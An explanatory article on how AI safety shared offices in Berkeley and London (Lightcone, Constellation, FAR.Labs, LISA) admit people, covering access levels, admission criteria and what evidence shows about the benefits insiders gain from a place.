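# Invitation-only access and social gatekeeping at AI safety hubs

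## The shared offices of AI safety and the kinds of access they give

An AI safety hub is a shared workspace for people from several AI safety organisations and some independent researchers. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. People in the field do technical research, policy work and forecasting. The main hubs are in Berkeley, California, and in London. They mostly resemble ordinary coworking offices, with desks, monitors, call booths and snacks, but money alone does not buy a desk. Each hub selects its users by application, invitation or both.

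People in the field disagree about how hubs choose their users. Critics say that admission depends on personal networks and reputation, and that it gives those inside an unfair advantage in jobs and grants over equally able people outside. Organisers answer that someone has to choose, because a hub only works if its users can concentrate and can trust one another with sensitive research. The two sides overlap a little. Oliver Habryka, who founded one of the early hubs, wrote in October 2022 of worrying about exclusion from "some important inner circle" and fearing that the office had made such worries worse for everyone. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, later published the message.

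### Why the field has shared offices

The early hubs grew out of two overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members came to see AI catastrophe as one of the most pressing problems. The rationality community formed around LessWrong, a discussion site about clear thinking whose writers were early to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Both communities had many members in Berkeley, which largely explains why so many of the offices are there.

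The fullest account of what the offices are for comes from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023. Its founders started from the problem that people who finish a training programme or a relevant doctorate find few jobs to apply for. Some carry on as independent researchers, and LISA holds that researchers working alone get less done. Without a network, they struggle to find a co-founder or a first colleague. They also lose time setting up a legal entity that can receive a grant, and have nobody nearby who will spend ten minutes criticising a half-formed idea. An ordinary rented office does not help much with any of this, and strangers at the next desk may overhear research conversations that should stay private. A London office could also serve the many engineers and researchers there who cannot or will not move to California because of visas, partners or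 family.

Constellation, the largest of the Berkeley hubs, puts more weight on time. A conference ends after a few days, but an office runs all year. According to Constellation's job notice *Director of Site Services*, this lets relationships and conversations develop, and trust can follow.

These claims are plausible, but they all come from people who were raising money or hiring staff for a hub. LISA's founders don't compare researchers who have a desk at a hub with similar researchers who don't, so their point about working alone is best taken as their reason for opening an office, not yet as a finding.

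### The hubs in Berkeley and London

The team now known as Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, ran the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR (now FAR.AI, a research nonprofit), AI Impacts and Encultured. Trainees from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, also worked there, as did many independents. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices in total, including guests and party-goers. Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000 and contractors about $5,000. Including staff time, the total was roughly $1.4 million a year. The offices closed after Lightcone's leaders had lost confidence in the wider community they were serving.

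That same month, one of the tenants, FAR.AI, opened a successor called FAR.Labs, also in Berkeley. In its first public call for applications, FAR.Labs reported about 30 members, most of them from four "anchor" organisations. According to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), the users that December were FAR.AI, AI Impacts, MATS and several independent researchers, so at least two of Lightcone's three resident organisations had moved there. Membership has since grown to about 40. Members pay fees towards running costs. The hub also receives money from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation that works alongside it, lists a grant of $1.7 million over three years for the hub, on top of earlier support in March 2023.

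Constellation is much bigger. It began as a project of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and now belongs to an independent nonprofit, the Constellation Institute. Constellation says its interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, used to work at Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also provides much of Constellation's funding. In June 2023 it recommended $3 million for an office that about 20 organisations and some of the funder's own staff were then using. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* also lists a general grant of $3.2 million and two grants totalling $16.75 million, which brings the total to just under $23 million.

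It is unclear how many people use Constellation today. Its 2025 recruitment notices, such as *Program Manager, Hosting*, gave a figure of "over 100 people per week". By June 2026, its *Expression of Interest* put the figure at over 200 a week, in a paragraph otherwise almost identical. Another 2026 notice, *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist*, which survives as an undated copy on a job board, gives 200 to 400 people per *day*, across five floors. These figures can all be true, but "over 200 per week" would be an odd way to describe a building used by 300 people a day. The weekly number may be a stock phrase that lags behind actual use, or the daily one may include staff and event guests. Either way, the hub has at least doubled in about a year by its own count, and hundreds more researchers come each year on shorter visits.

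Unlike the other shared offices, Lighthaven mainly hosts conferences, residencies and training programmes. It is a campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley, a former hotel that Lightcone Infrastructure renovated. Only some 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own team, have a permanent place there, compared with the hundred or more who had near-permanent access to the old offices. Lighthaven is therefore a hub only in a loose sense, though it can feel much like one for the few weeks when a programme is in residence. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that in 2025 the campus took in about $3.2 million, mostly from paying clients, and spent $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest. Private donations covered the difference.

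LISA is a registered charity that had five full-time staff in early 2025, when it advertised for a new chief executive. Its residents then included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Half a dozen training programmes also used the office, as did individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities, according to LISA. The figure of 50 counts affiliations rather than people, so it is not directly comparable with the Berkeley figures. Long-term residents pay rates that vary with their circumstances, and the chief executive's job includes raising the rest of LISA's funding from donors.

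### The ladder of access

Access to a hub comes in roughly six levels: a public event, an approved event, a guest visit, a cohort programme, individual hosting and organisational hosting. Hosting means standing permission to work from the hub, which FAR.Labs and LISA call membership. No hub uses exactly this scheme, and the levels overlap somewhat, but most of what the hubs offer fits somewhere in it.

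Public events give the least access and require little more than a sign-up. LISA has listed a fireside chat with Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, on its open calendar, along with a follow-up session to an effective altruism conference, which had a waiting list. A stranger can hear the talk, see the room and talk to whoever stays behind, but doesn't get a desk, and the people there have little reason to remember them.

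An event that requires approval looks much the same from outside, except that the organisers decide who comes. When FAR.Labs and the discussion group Ai Salon held an evening on AI safety funding, Ai Salon warned that space was tight and that the hosts could not always accept everyone. Constellation has run a day of talks and meetings called Unsupervised Learning, which it marked as private, showing the address only to people who registered. The day included time for one-to-one meetings and for attendees to catch up on their own work, which is fairly close to an ordinary day at the hub.

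Guest access in the strict sense requires an invitation from someone who already has access. Members of the Lightcone Offices could bring guests, and often did. Lightcone estimated that the true number of visitors was 30 to 50 per cent higher than its keycard records showed, because guests had no keycards. LISA's residents can also host visitors. A guest can eat lunch and join a conversation, but needs a new invitation for each visit.

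Hub staff also grant a second kind of short visit, which doesn't require knowing a member. FAR.AI's *Programs* page offers visitors up to four weeks free, by application. Constellation also takes short-term visitors, including experienced people from other industries who are thinking of moving into the field. Mox, a community space in San Francisco, lets staff of partner organisations come twice a month for free. Mox says they count as full members on those days, with access to desks, conference rooms and members-only events, and that it will fast-track their applications if they later apply for full membership.

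A cohort programme is a fellowship or residency with a public application, start and end dates, and a desk at a hub. Constellation's Visiting Fellowship, for example, is mainly a way to get a desk. Fellows keep their existing jobs or research projects and work from Berkeley for three to six months, at least three days a week on average. They get round-the-clock access to the office, lunch and dinner every weekday, and housing and travel. There is no stipend, though Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* invites applicants to mention if money is an obstacle. Constellation has aimed the programme at people who have not spent much time in the office before, particularly people from outside the San Francisco Bay Area. More than 100 researchers took part in 2024. Fellows cannot simply renew, because the limit is six months in any two years.

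Other cohorts join primarily for a research programme, and office access is one of the benefits. Constellation's Astra Fellowship pairs less experienced researchers with senior advisers and promises a stipend and about $15,000 per fellow per month for computing, as well as workspace. In London, LASR Labs runs its research programme full-time and in person from LISA. Participants apply to the programme, and a place includes access to the hub. LISA advertises full workstations, lunchtime talks, a weekly breakfast club and access to well-known researchers to organisations considering running a programme there.

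A fellow may be materially better off than a permanent member, who normally has to find somewhere to live. But individual hosting, unlike a fellowship, does not end after a few months. According to its *Programs* page, Constellation reserves "ongoing access" for established people and organisations already in its network whose work fits its mission. FAR.Labs sells longer memberships to those it accepts, which include an adjustable desk with a 4K monitor, bookable meeting rooms, and catered lunch and dinner every day.

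LISA splits this level in two. Under LISA's *Membership overview*, a visiting member has a main workplace elsewhere and comes in occasionally. They can use the communal areas, reserve a coworking space and join the hub's Slack, a private chat service. A resident has a desk at any hour, meals, meeting rooms and some help with immigration and accommodation. Slack is the only benefit listed that also works from another city.

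Organisational hosting gives the most access. An organisation can apply to LISA as a single body, and its people can then reserve fixed desks or hot desks directly, with the privileges of residents. It can also take a private office if one is free, and run events, workshops and whole seasonal programmes from the building. An individual member can bring in a guest only for the day, but an organisation that hires somebody or accepts them onto a programme in practice gives them a desk at the hub for months or years. Most members of FAR.Labs in 2023 had already arrived this way, through one of the four anchor organisations. LISA still reserves the right to withdraw membership at its complete discretion, from an entire organisation or from a single member of its staff.

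## How people are admitted

In the summer of 2022, newcomers who wanted to work among AI safety researchers in Berkeley could try two offices, the Lightcone Offices and Constellation. ES and Vaidehi, two members of the local effective altruism community, wrote a guide to the area that year in which they described both offices as selective and told readers they were unlikely to get regular access. They deliberately left out application links and, for privacy, the addresses. They also warned that the acceptance criteria were "not always legible", so people who were turned down might never learn why.

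Legible criteria are admission rules that an outsider can read and use to predict a decision, or at least to understand it afterwards. The guide came closest to giving such a rule when it said that people whose projects did not excite the Lightcone team would probably not get into Lightcone. An outsider would probably struggle to use this rule without already knowing the team's tastes. About 140 people had access to Lightcone at the time, and around 40 came in during a given week.

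Constellation was even harder to get into. Besides the staff of Redwood Research, which then ran it, the office hosted people from ten organisations that ES and Vaidehi listed by name, including two large funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. It catered more to organisations than to independent researchers, and as of July 2022 it had no application form. (This seems inconsistent with the decision to withhold a link for "either office", though a form may have existed earlier.) The obvious way to get in was to get a job with one of the organisations already there.

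The remaining way in was as a guest, since both offices let members bring visitors. ES and Vaidehi recommended meals there as a good way to meet people for anyone who had an invitation. For everyone else, they suggested monthly dinners at two group houses, picnics, hikes and a group chat for rock climbers. Although nobody designed this as an admissions procedure, someone who knew no one in Berkeley had to start by making acquaintances, which put people who dislike parties at a disadvantage.

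### The three tests at the Lightcone Offices

In January 2023, when Lightcone told members that its offices would close, Ben Pace, who helped run them, explained in an internal message how the team had decided most invitations. One test was whether the team respected or was excited by a person's work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Another was good standing in effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. The team also kept out people it thought would repel many others in the office.

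Pace gave examples for the last two. Signs of good standing included widely read research, major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and a record of founding organisations that had made a lot happen. Standing also passed from an organisation to its staff and affiliates, so a person could qualify without having done anything notable. People counted as repellent if they lacked basic social skills, if many others found them frightening, or if they had broken important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault. This category is strange because it groups social clumsiness with assault, which hardly anyone would object to as a reason for shutting someone out of an office. Clumsiness is a different sort of fault, and putting the two under one heading makes it easier to treat a clumsy person as a hazard.

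Pace wrote that the test of good standing had "really dominated" the choices of the previous 12 months, and disliked the result. More and more of the people admitted on that basis did not seem to Pace to be there because they cared about ethics, and Pace did not know of any great work they had done. The trainees from MATS were a related disappointment. Many came for two and a half months, but Pace would have preferred to spend about four days thinking through problems with a larger group at a workshop, and then invest in the few who stood out.

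In the October 2022 message that also mentioned inner circles, Oliver Habryka described strong social pressure to keep "interesting but socially slightly awkward people" out of Lightcone, admitted giving in to it, and called this "probably a terrible mistake".

Pace wanted stricter admissions, while Habryka wished the office had let in some of the people it kept out. Critics of gatekeeping can therefore cite Habryka more easily than Pace, who complained that the office was too welcoming to people with the right connections. The two accounts are still compatible, since in both the office selected people partly by reputation and manner when it was supposed to select them by the quality of their work.

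This is better evidence than most of what exists on the subject, because the people who made the decisions were describing their own errors, at first to their own members. Habryka also wrote his message before the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major funder of effective altruism, so hindsight about that scandal did not shape it. But both authors were disillusioned with the community when they wrote. Neither said how many people applied or how many the team turned away, and neither described any case in enough detail for a reader to judge whether the decision was wrong.

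### How standing displaces work

Pace reported what the tests had become but did not explain how they changed. The likely reason is that reading a person's research properly takes hours, while finding out who funds them takes a minute. AI safety is also young enough that two competent readers may disagree about whether the research is any good. A small team with an office to run will come to rely on the quicker check, probably without deciding to. If it then admits whole organisations, it accepts their staff largely on trust.

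Access to the office eventually becomes a sign of good standing itself. A keycard shows that Lightcone approved of somebody, which gives newcomers a reason to want one beyond the workspace. Pace reported that one person at the office often could not tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or was working out "how the system of reward" operated, because the questions sounded so similar. Another newcomer was looking for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two of the best-known thinkers on AI risk. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities mattered, the person admitted to knowing little about him and to repeating something a colleague often said. As more people learn to display the signs of standing, organisers can learn less from those signs about anybody's work.

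C. S. Lewis described a more general form of this in a 1944 lecture, *The Inner Ring*. An inner ring is an informal group within a school, a profession or an army. It has no elections or membership list, but its members know roughly who belongs, and outsiders can want very badly to get in. Lewis thought this desire was dangerous because a decent person who has nearly got inside will go along with something slightly shabby if people whose good opinion matters to them ask in a friendly tone. He did not think the groups were wicked in themselves, since colleagues who trust each other will always talk in private.

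A hub keeps a list of members, so it is not an inner ring in Lewis's strict sense. It resembles one because the standard for getting onto the list was mostly unwritten at Lightcone, and because smaller circles form among people who already have keycards. By Habryka's account, even he felt the anxiety, though he founded the office and had as much say as anyone over its membership.

In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley formally interviewed fewer than ten people, most of them involved in AI alignment to some extent, and talked more casually with about 30. The visitor turned the experiences of about ten of them into short anonymous stories. In one, a newcomer called Valentine happens to meet Rosaline, an established professional, who seems to like him and invites him to an after-hours party at an office, a kind of party he hadn't known existed. Several prominent alignment researchers are there,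 and the conversations give him ideas that may help his research. He later compares meeting Rosaline to a computer game in which talking to the right character unlocks the next event, and wonders whether he should talk to people like her more often.

Valentine gets in because a stranger liked him, and he concludes that he should seek out more strangers of that kind. Nobody asks to see his work, and nobody in the story behaves badly. The person behind the story still stood by it when it was published some months later. But the collection's author chose stories that seemed either typical or surprising, filled some gaps by guesswork, and did not know how representative they were. The story is good evidence that people could reach leading researchers this way in 2023, but weak evidence of how often they did. Because it concerns a party, it is no evidence of how any hub chose its members.

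### Public applications for fellowships

In autumn 2023, Constellation opened public applications for two programmes, the Astra Fellowship and what it then called the Visiting Researcher Program, with a deadline of 17 November. Sixteen months earlier, the office had no application form. Constellation urged people who were unsure of their fit to apply, and let anyone refer somebody else through a separate form. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*, organisers expected to tell every applicant within a week whether they had reached the second round, and to make final decisions by 1 December.

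The current Astra process is more elaborate. For the technical stream that started in September 2026, candidates submitted a résumé and at least two references. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists four stages: an initial screening, a coding test with a "referral check", work tests, and an interview. The stated requirements are strong Python, basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, the ability to learn quickly, and the initiative to take on and solve vague problems. Some mentors have further requirements, such as "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. In the strategy stream, each mentor chooses the middle stage, which may be a work test or a request for writing samples, alongside a referral check.

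These criteria are clear enough that a candidate can tell what to study, and someone who fails the coding test knows roughly what went wrong. The role of references is less clear. Both streams encourage applicants to include, "when possible", a referee who belongs to the Constellation network. This adds vouching, an insider's recommendation that counts towards admission, to an otherwise open process. Constellation does not require such a referee or state how much one matters. The request may be innocent, since staff can interpret praise much better when they know the referee's judgement than when it comes from an unfamiliar professor. Still, a candidate who has met somebody in the network has an advantage of unknown size over an equally able candidate who has not.

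In the technical stream, the referral check comes before the work tests. If staff use the check to shorten the list, they will reject some applicants because of what others think of them, before anyone has looked at a sample of their research. But staff might use it only to catch false claims.

It is also unclear how reliably applicants hear back. In the only comment under an announcement of the 2026 round on an effective altruism forum, someone asked whether anyone had heard anything after the coding test, and nobody replied there. One applicant's question is weak evidence to weigh against the 2023 timetable.

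The Visiting Fellowship involves less paperwork, but applicants are expected to be more established. In its May 2025 call, Constellation estimated that the form would take 20 to 45 minutes. The ideal candidate would already have funding and either a mentor or enough experience to direct their own work. Under the current terms, the fellowship is likewise for people who already work full-time on AI safety or something close to it. The form can be short partly because an employer or funder has usually already judged the applicant. Constellation takes a new group each quarter, and between rounds candidates can leave their details on an expression-of-interest form. Anyone can also refer a candidate by email, with a few words on why they would fit, but a referral is not required.

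Programmes for other kinds of worker have followed. In April 2026 Constellation and Kairos, which runs training programmes for people entering AI safety, invited applications for the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley for generalists such as programme managers, operations staff and founders. The two organisations argued that capable junior people drift into technical and policy fellowships because those paths are clear, even when research does not suit them. ES and Vaidehi made much the same complaint in 2022 about the Berkeley offices, one of which Constellation runs.

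### Hosting and invitations at Constellation

Constellation offers hosting to "select individuals and teams", who must be established and in its network to get ongoing access. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they qualify, because these terms don't specify how many papers make a person established, or whether the network includes former fellows or people who once gave a talk there.

Constellation now has some kind of membership application. *Program Coordinator (UX)*, a 2026 Constellation job notice, says the coordinator will help evaluate membership applications, "considering fit and theory of change". A theory of change is an account of how a piece of work is supposed to lead to its intended result, so a candidate should be able to explain how their project would make AI safer. A stranger can prepare that explanation but can do less about "fit", which is vaguer.

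Constellation also seeks people out. Its 2025 notice for a hosting manager asked the new hire to find promising participants through direct outreach, relationships with key organisations and community networks, and to handle unsolicited requests and applications. An earlier notice, *Program Manager*, called the network "a curated group" and mentioned outreach tailored to individual candidates. That job also included defining the selection criteria and recruiting advisers to help apply them. Constellation's *General expression of interest* calls this work "network curation", which covers the terms on which people take part and the policies and tools for choosing them. Constellation evidently has, or plans to have, internal rules, but outsiders mostly see the phrase "select individuals and teams".

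Two researchers with equally good papers might come to a hub's attention in different ways. One used to work with somebody at a resident organisation, who mentions the researcher to the hosting staff, and they send an invitation to visit before the researcher has thought of asking. The other has never met anyone there, finds the website and writes in. Staff may treat both fairly from then on, but they already have a former colleague's opinion of the first, who also didn't need to know that hosting existed.

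The job notices list duties but do not show how many members arrived by each route. They also contain evidence that connections are not all that counts. In its 2025 hosting notice, Constellation sought someone with strong judgement about candidates, including the ability to gauge technical depth and research quality. Constellation was therefore at least trying to hire people who could make the check that Lightcone's staff had neglected. The notice also allowed the new manager to redesign selection and form a strategy on long-term hosting, so the rules for permanent places may have been unsettled as recently as 2025.

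Access to events is also partly open and partly dependent on acquaintance. The second edition of Unsupervised Learning, the private day of talks, was by invitation, for researchers from frontier AI companies and some independent research organisations. Constellation told invitees that anyone they knew who was interested could request a place through the event page, so an outsider could ask to attend but would most likely hear about the event from someone on the guest list. It also told invitees that they could arrange to work at the hub for a day by giving one of the organisers a date.

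The description of who should attend Unsupervised Learning treated people differently depending on their employer. It welcomed anyone who worked on frontier AI safety, but people at frontier AI companies only had to be interested in safety. This was probably deliberate, because Constellation describes the event as a workshop for industry professionals, and people who build advanced AI are an obvious group to reach. It does mean that a person's employer can help them get in, regardless of the quality of their safety work.

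### Applying to FAR.Labs and LISA

FAR.Labs filled most of its first 30 places before it held an open call in late 2023. Members had to be actively working on AI safety, either technical or governance, or on related tasks such as field-building, advocacy and fundraising. FAR.Labs hoped to add one to three organisations and "perhaps a handful" of independents, for a total of 40 to 50 people, and said that organisations took priority. A lone researcher could infer that organisations would take most of the 10 to 20 remaining places and that the odds of getting one were poor. FAR.Labs did not explain in the call how staff would choose between eligible independents.

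The present route starts on a public website, where *Contact Far.AI* directs people who want to work from the office to a Member & Visitor Form and people who want to attend events to another form. FAR.AI invites both individuals and organisations, including a research collaborator who needs a base for one project. It does not ask for a referee or a connection to a member in these invitations. Of the hubs that offer standing access, FAR.Labs now seems the easiest for a stranger to approach, though this does not mean it is easy to get into.

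LISA has been the most explicit about who judges applications. In its launch statement, it promised that its own team and an advisory board of people from its member organisations would assess applicants' commitment to its mission, existing research competence and "cultural fit". They would draw on experience of choosing mentors and trainees for MATS and, where appropriate, ask MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers for references. A resident would normally need a record of good AI safety research "or a convincing reference", and signs of humility and curiosity.

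That alternative lets people at the start of a career get in without publications, but it helps some of them much more than others. Someone who has just finished MATS has a mentor whose name the judges will recognise, while a self-taught engineer with the same ability may have nobody to ask. LISA also defines cultural fit better than Lightcone defined "repellent", because it spells out the attitude it wants. But curiosity and humility are hard to show on a form, and much easier to assess for a judge who has had lunch with the candidate.

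LISA's advisory board is drawn from the people who run the organisations in the building. They know the field, so they can judge applicants' work better than most office managers could. But they are also choosing their own neighbours, some of whom may compete with them for staff and funding. There is no sign that the board has misused this position, though a rejected applicant might still wonder whether it had.

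LISA's first tenants came through personal contacts, since the hub had advertised only by word of mouth before that statement. The statement included an application link, and in reply to a comment LISA promised to judge each application on the criteria in its membership document. It expected many applicants to be visitors from abroad, or British experts who wanted a desk once or twice a week.

LISA has since changed its types of membership. An earlier version of its membership overview listed affiliates, visiting members, residents and organisations. The later version lists only visiting members and organisations, and its application link is for visiting membership. Organisations still get "resident privileges" for their people, so an individual who wants a permanent desk may now do better to join an organisation than to apply alone. The other route is through a cohort programme. On its events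 calendar, LISA counts people as members whether they were admitted individually, through an organisation or through a programme.

Some activities at LISA require very little evidence from applicants. Applicants to the *Saturday AI Safety Studio*, a series of working sessions at LISA's office in 2026, filled in a short form, and those shortlisted had a 15-minute call about their interests and motives. Applications closed two days before the first session, and each group had 15 places. The organisers said they would be selective and wanted real commitment, but someone with no publications and no friends in the field could plausibly get in.

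### Keeping a place and losing it

Most places that strangers can get through a public application are temporary, though FAR.Labs' longer memberships and LISA's visiting membership are exceptions. Constellation's published application routes lead mainly to fellowships and other programmes that last a few months, but a fellowship can help an unknown person become known. Alex Mallen, a visiting fellow in 2024, later joined Redwood Research, and researchers hired by a resident organisation no longer need to secure a place on their own.

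Standing access can end too. LISA planned to review its residents' impact regularly to check that the hub was still the best place for their work, and to have the research fellows it hoped to fund report every three months. It can also withdraw membership at its complete discretion, including from participants in programmes that use the building. LISA can therefore exclude someone whom a training programme has selected using published criteria, tests and interviews. Rules this broad are fairly common in private workspaces, and they let staff act quickly when a member is harassing others or leaking confidential work. However, members have to trust staff to use the rule sensibly.

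Members of the Lightcone Offices lost their access through no fault of their own when the offices closed. Pace announced the closure on 26 January 2023 and gave them until 24 March, about eight weeks. Pace had already talked for about 45 minutes with the leaders of each of the three resident organisations and with 13 other people, mainly about how the closure would affect them and how to soften the effects. Members could send anonymous comments, and Pace thought the date was late enough to avoid disrupting any MATS mentorships. Pace also offered to introduce anyone who wanted to stay to the landlord, WeWork. Its offices there cost between $1,000 and $6,000 a month, which an organisation with a grant could probably afford but many independent researchers could not.

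## What insiders gain in knowledge, collaborators and jobs

Members of the Lightcone Offices who lost their desks in 2023 could have rented new ones at a WeWork, but they would not have had the same people around them. Critics of gatekeeping mostly care about access to those people. Somebody who works near them may hear about unpublished research and unadvertised jobs. They can also get quick criticism of an idea, find a co-author, and show other researchers that they are good, and one of those researchers may eventually recommend them to an employer.

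Organisers agree that insiders gain most of these benefits, and they advertise them. In its 2025 call for visiting fellows, Constellation described working there as one of the fastest ways to get "real context" on AI safety. On its research page, it quotes Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who credits conversations at Constellation with shaping his views on which dangers and research questions matter most, and with giving him "a researcher network that I've found very valuable for my career". Organisers and critics therefore disagree mainly about how much a hub helps, and how much of their success insiders would have had anyway.

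Constellation itself may not have known what people gain from using the hub. In *Program Manager, Community*, a notice for a job it has since filled, Constellation said that the way people interact at the hub had received little attention for a year or more and that nobody had ever been in charge of it. The new manager's possible duties included building systems to measure Constellation's effect on the people who use it.

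### What the placement figures can and cannot tell

In recent calls for applicants, Constellation has reported that over 80 per cent of the first cohort of its Astra Fellowship now work full-time in AI safety, at employers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Constellation also reports that 75 people took part in the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), a one-month course it ran with Redwood Research. It says over 20 per cent of graduates went on to full-time safety jobs at top organisations, which is at least 16 people if everyone graduated.

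The Astra percentage is harder to convert into people because bruce, the forum user who announced the 2026 round, gave the 80 per cent figure without the size of the cohort. In a cohort of 20, two people choosing differently would change the rate by ten percentage points. The rate also depends on who is counted. For the Generator Residency, Kairos and Constellation hope to place a majority of "job-seeking residents" within 12 months, so a resident who returns to university would not count as a failure. This is a sensible target, but a rate calculated that way will be higher than one that includes everybody.

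Even with a complete figure, measuring the effect of access requires subtracting the share of the same people who would have found such jobs without the programme. If half of Astra's fellows would have found one anyway, an 80 per cent rate means a gain of 30 percentage points, but if three quarters would have, the gain is five points. MLAB could have had the larger effect despite its much lower rate. If 2 per cent of its participants would otherwise have ended up in safety jobs, it raised their chances by about 18 points.

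Many Astra fellows probably would have found safety jobs anyway. For its current strategy stream, Constellation looks for people who already know a lot about catastrophic risks from AI, are "highly agentic" and can work on difficult, vague problems. Constellation says the organisations it hosts consistently name strategic thinking and high agency as traits they want in new staff. A programme that picks people for the traits employers want will report good placements even if it teaches them nothing (a selection effect). Constellation would reply that fellows still have something to learn, because candidates from established safety programmes often lack these traits at the level a full-time job requires. That may be true, but a placement rate doesn't show how much the programme helped.

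Other programmes report a similar figure. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, gives 80 per cent for people who took part in MATS before 2025, and says 10 per cent of them founded safety organisations. The review also cites Chris Clay's summary of several technical and governance programmes, which gives around 80 per cent as well, though both Clay and the reviewer distrust that estimate. If programmes with different mentors and subjects all place about four fifths of their people, the reason may be the kind of person selective fellowships admit. Or the programmes may all help about equally, perhaps partly through the hubs that several of them use.

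A better test would compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. If staff score everyone and admit those above a cutoff, applicants just either side of it differ very little in ability, so a large gap in their later careers would mostly come from admission itself. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It suits these programmes quite well, because admission near the cutoff involves a lot of luck. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts acceptance rates at many fellowships below 3 per cent and notes that some get thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers very little time for each. Even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later job performance.

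The main difficulty is the small sample. With 40 people on each side of the admission line, and job rates of 80 and 50 per cent, the margin of error would be about 20 points either way. A sample that size could detect a gain of 30 points but not one of 10, so a hub would have to pool several cohorts and persuade rejected applicants to answer a survey. Some of those applicants will have joined another fellowship, and for them the comparison would be between Astra and the next best programme.

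It would also measure the combined effect of everything the fellowship provides. Besides the office, Astra fellows get a mentor, a stipend of about $8,000 a month and help finding a job. To measure the effect of the office alone, Constellation would have to give some fellows the same mentor, money and help in another city, ideally choosing them by lottery.

A fellowship could help its fellows while leaving outsiders worse off. If an organisation has one post and gives it to a fellow, an equally good outsider misses out and the field gains no researchers. For critics worried about fairness, this matters more than whether the fellowship helps fellows. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would then also exaggerate the benefit, because some of those applicants would have lost jobs to fellows.

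### Advice and news from people nearby

No hub has such a comparison, so the best causal evidence comes from other workplaces. That evidence has to be matched to what a hub is supposed to provide, starting with advice. Constellation says some of its most valuable discussions happen informally over lunch or dinner, when one person describes their work, another offers an idea or help, and they soon end up working together. People can also drop by a colleague's office for an immediate opinion.

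*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied whether knowledge spreads this way in one of the largest technology coworking buildings in the United States. The building's staff assigned vacant rooms to firms from a waiting list, so its 251 start-ups became neighbours more or less by chance. The study tracked which web technologies each firm adopted after another firm on its floor was already using them. These included tools for logging errors on a website, where a neighbour's experience could save weeks of trial and error.

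Firms within 20 metres of each other were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a technology from one another. Beyond that distance, being on the same floor made no more difference than being on separate floors, except that the effect reached about 30 metres if the walk between two rooms passed through a kitchen or another common area. The effect was stronger when a firm had many products to choose from or was choosing a type of technology it had never used, and it disappeared when there were few options. This fits the idea that neighbours were giving each other advice, because advice is most useful when the choice is hard.

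Every Friday there was a lunch in the building for about 250 people, and staff recorded the order in which they arrived. Close neighbours were more likely to attend the same lunches, and firms learned the most from dissimilar firms they socialised with. Roche and colleagues also found that firms with moderately diverse surroundings were better at raising money, but only if they socialised.

This evidence makes Constellation's account of its lunches look credible, but it also suggests that a keycard alone is of little use. In a building with several floors, a researcher may learn almost nothing from most of the other occupants unless they eat together, and daily catered meals make that fairly easy. Physical proximity also mattered less for start-ups that were already similar. People at a hub share a field and often a circle of friends, so they might gain less from a neighbour than the start-ups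 did, at least if the neighbour works on the same problem.

The study does not, however, answer the critics' main question of how much outsiders lose. All 251 firms were inside the building, and Roche and colleagues compared near neighbours with distant ones, so their figure of 2.5 points does not measure the difference between tenants and firms that never got a room. Choosing an error-logging tool is also much simpler than choosing a research question.

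News about jobs seems to depend less on closeness. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that weak ties, meaning acquaintances rather than close friends, especially help job-seekers, because close friends tend to know the same things. In experiments between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied the new contacts it recommended to more than 20 million members, so that some made more weak ties and others more strong ones. A new contact was more likely to lead to a job at the contact's employer the more connections the two people shared, up to about ten. Beyond that, the likelihood fell. Contacts who exchanged the fewest messages led to jobs most often.

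People make many acquaintances of this kind at a hub. A visiting fellow who sits at a different table every day for three months leaves knowing dozens of people at organisations that hire. Someone who has been there for two years probably gains less from each new acquaintance, since by then everyone knows the same people. If so, a first long visit brings most of the benefit for job-hunting, and permanent hosting adds less than its rank on the ladder of access suggests.

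This is an extrapolation, and the figure of ten shared connections should not be applied to a field so small that most people in it have several friends in common. LinkedIn could also see only that a member later joined a contact's employer, not whether the contact had mentioned the job.

Nobody seems to have counted the jobs that are never advertised. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), which tallies open posts at safety organisations, says that much senior hiring and hiring through networks is never advertised, but gives no number. Insiders very likely hear of these jobs first, but it is unknown whether that means a few posts a year or a large share of all posts.

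### Finding co-authors

Constellation says that "some papers only exist because their authors met at Constellation", and that others improved because people working on neighbouring problems shared what they knew. Below this it displays four papers on the behaviour of language models, including *Subliminal Learning* and *Persona Vectors*, but doesn't indicate which of them would not exist otherwise. Its advertisement for a hosting manager listed "curating useful introductions" among the ways to help people use the network, so newcomers may not need to be good at starting conversations.

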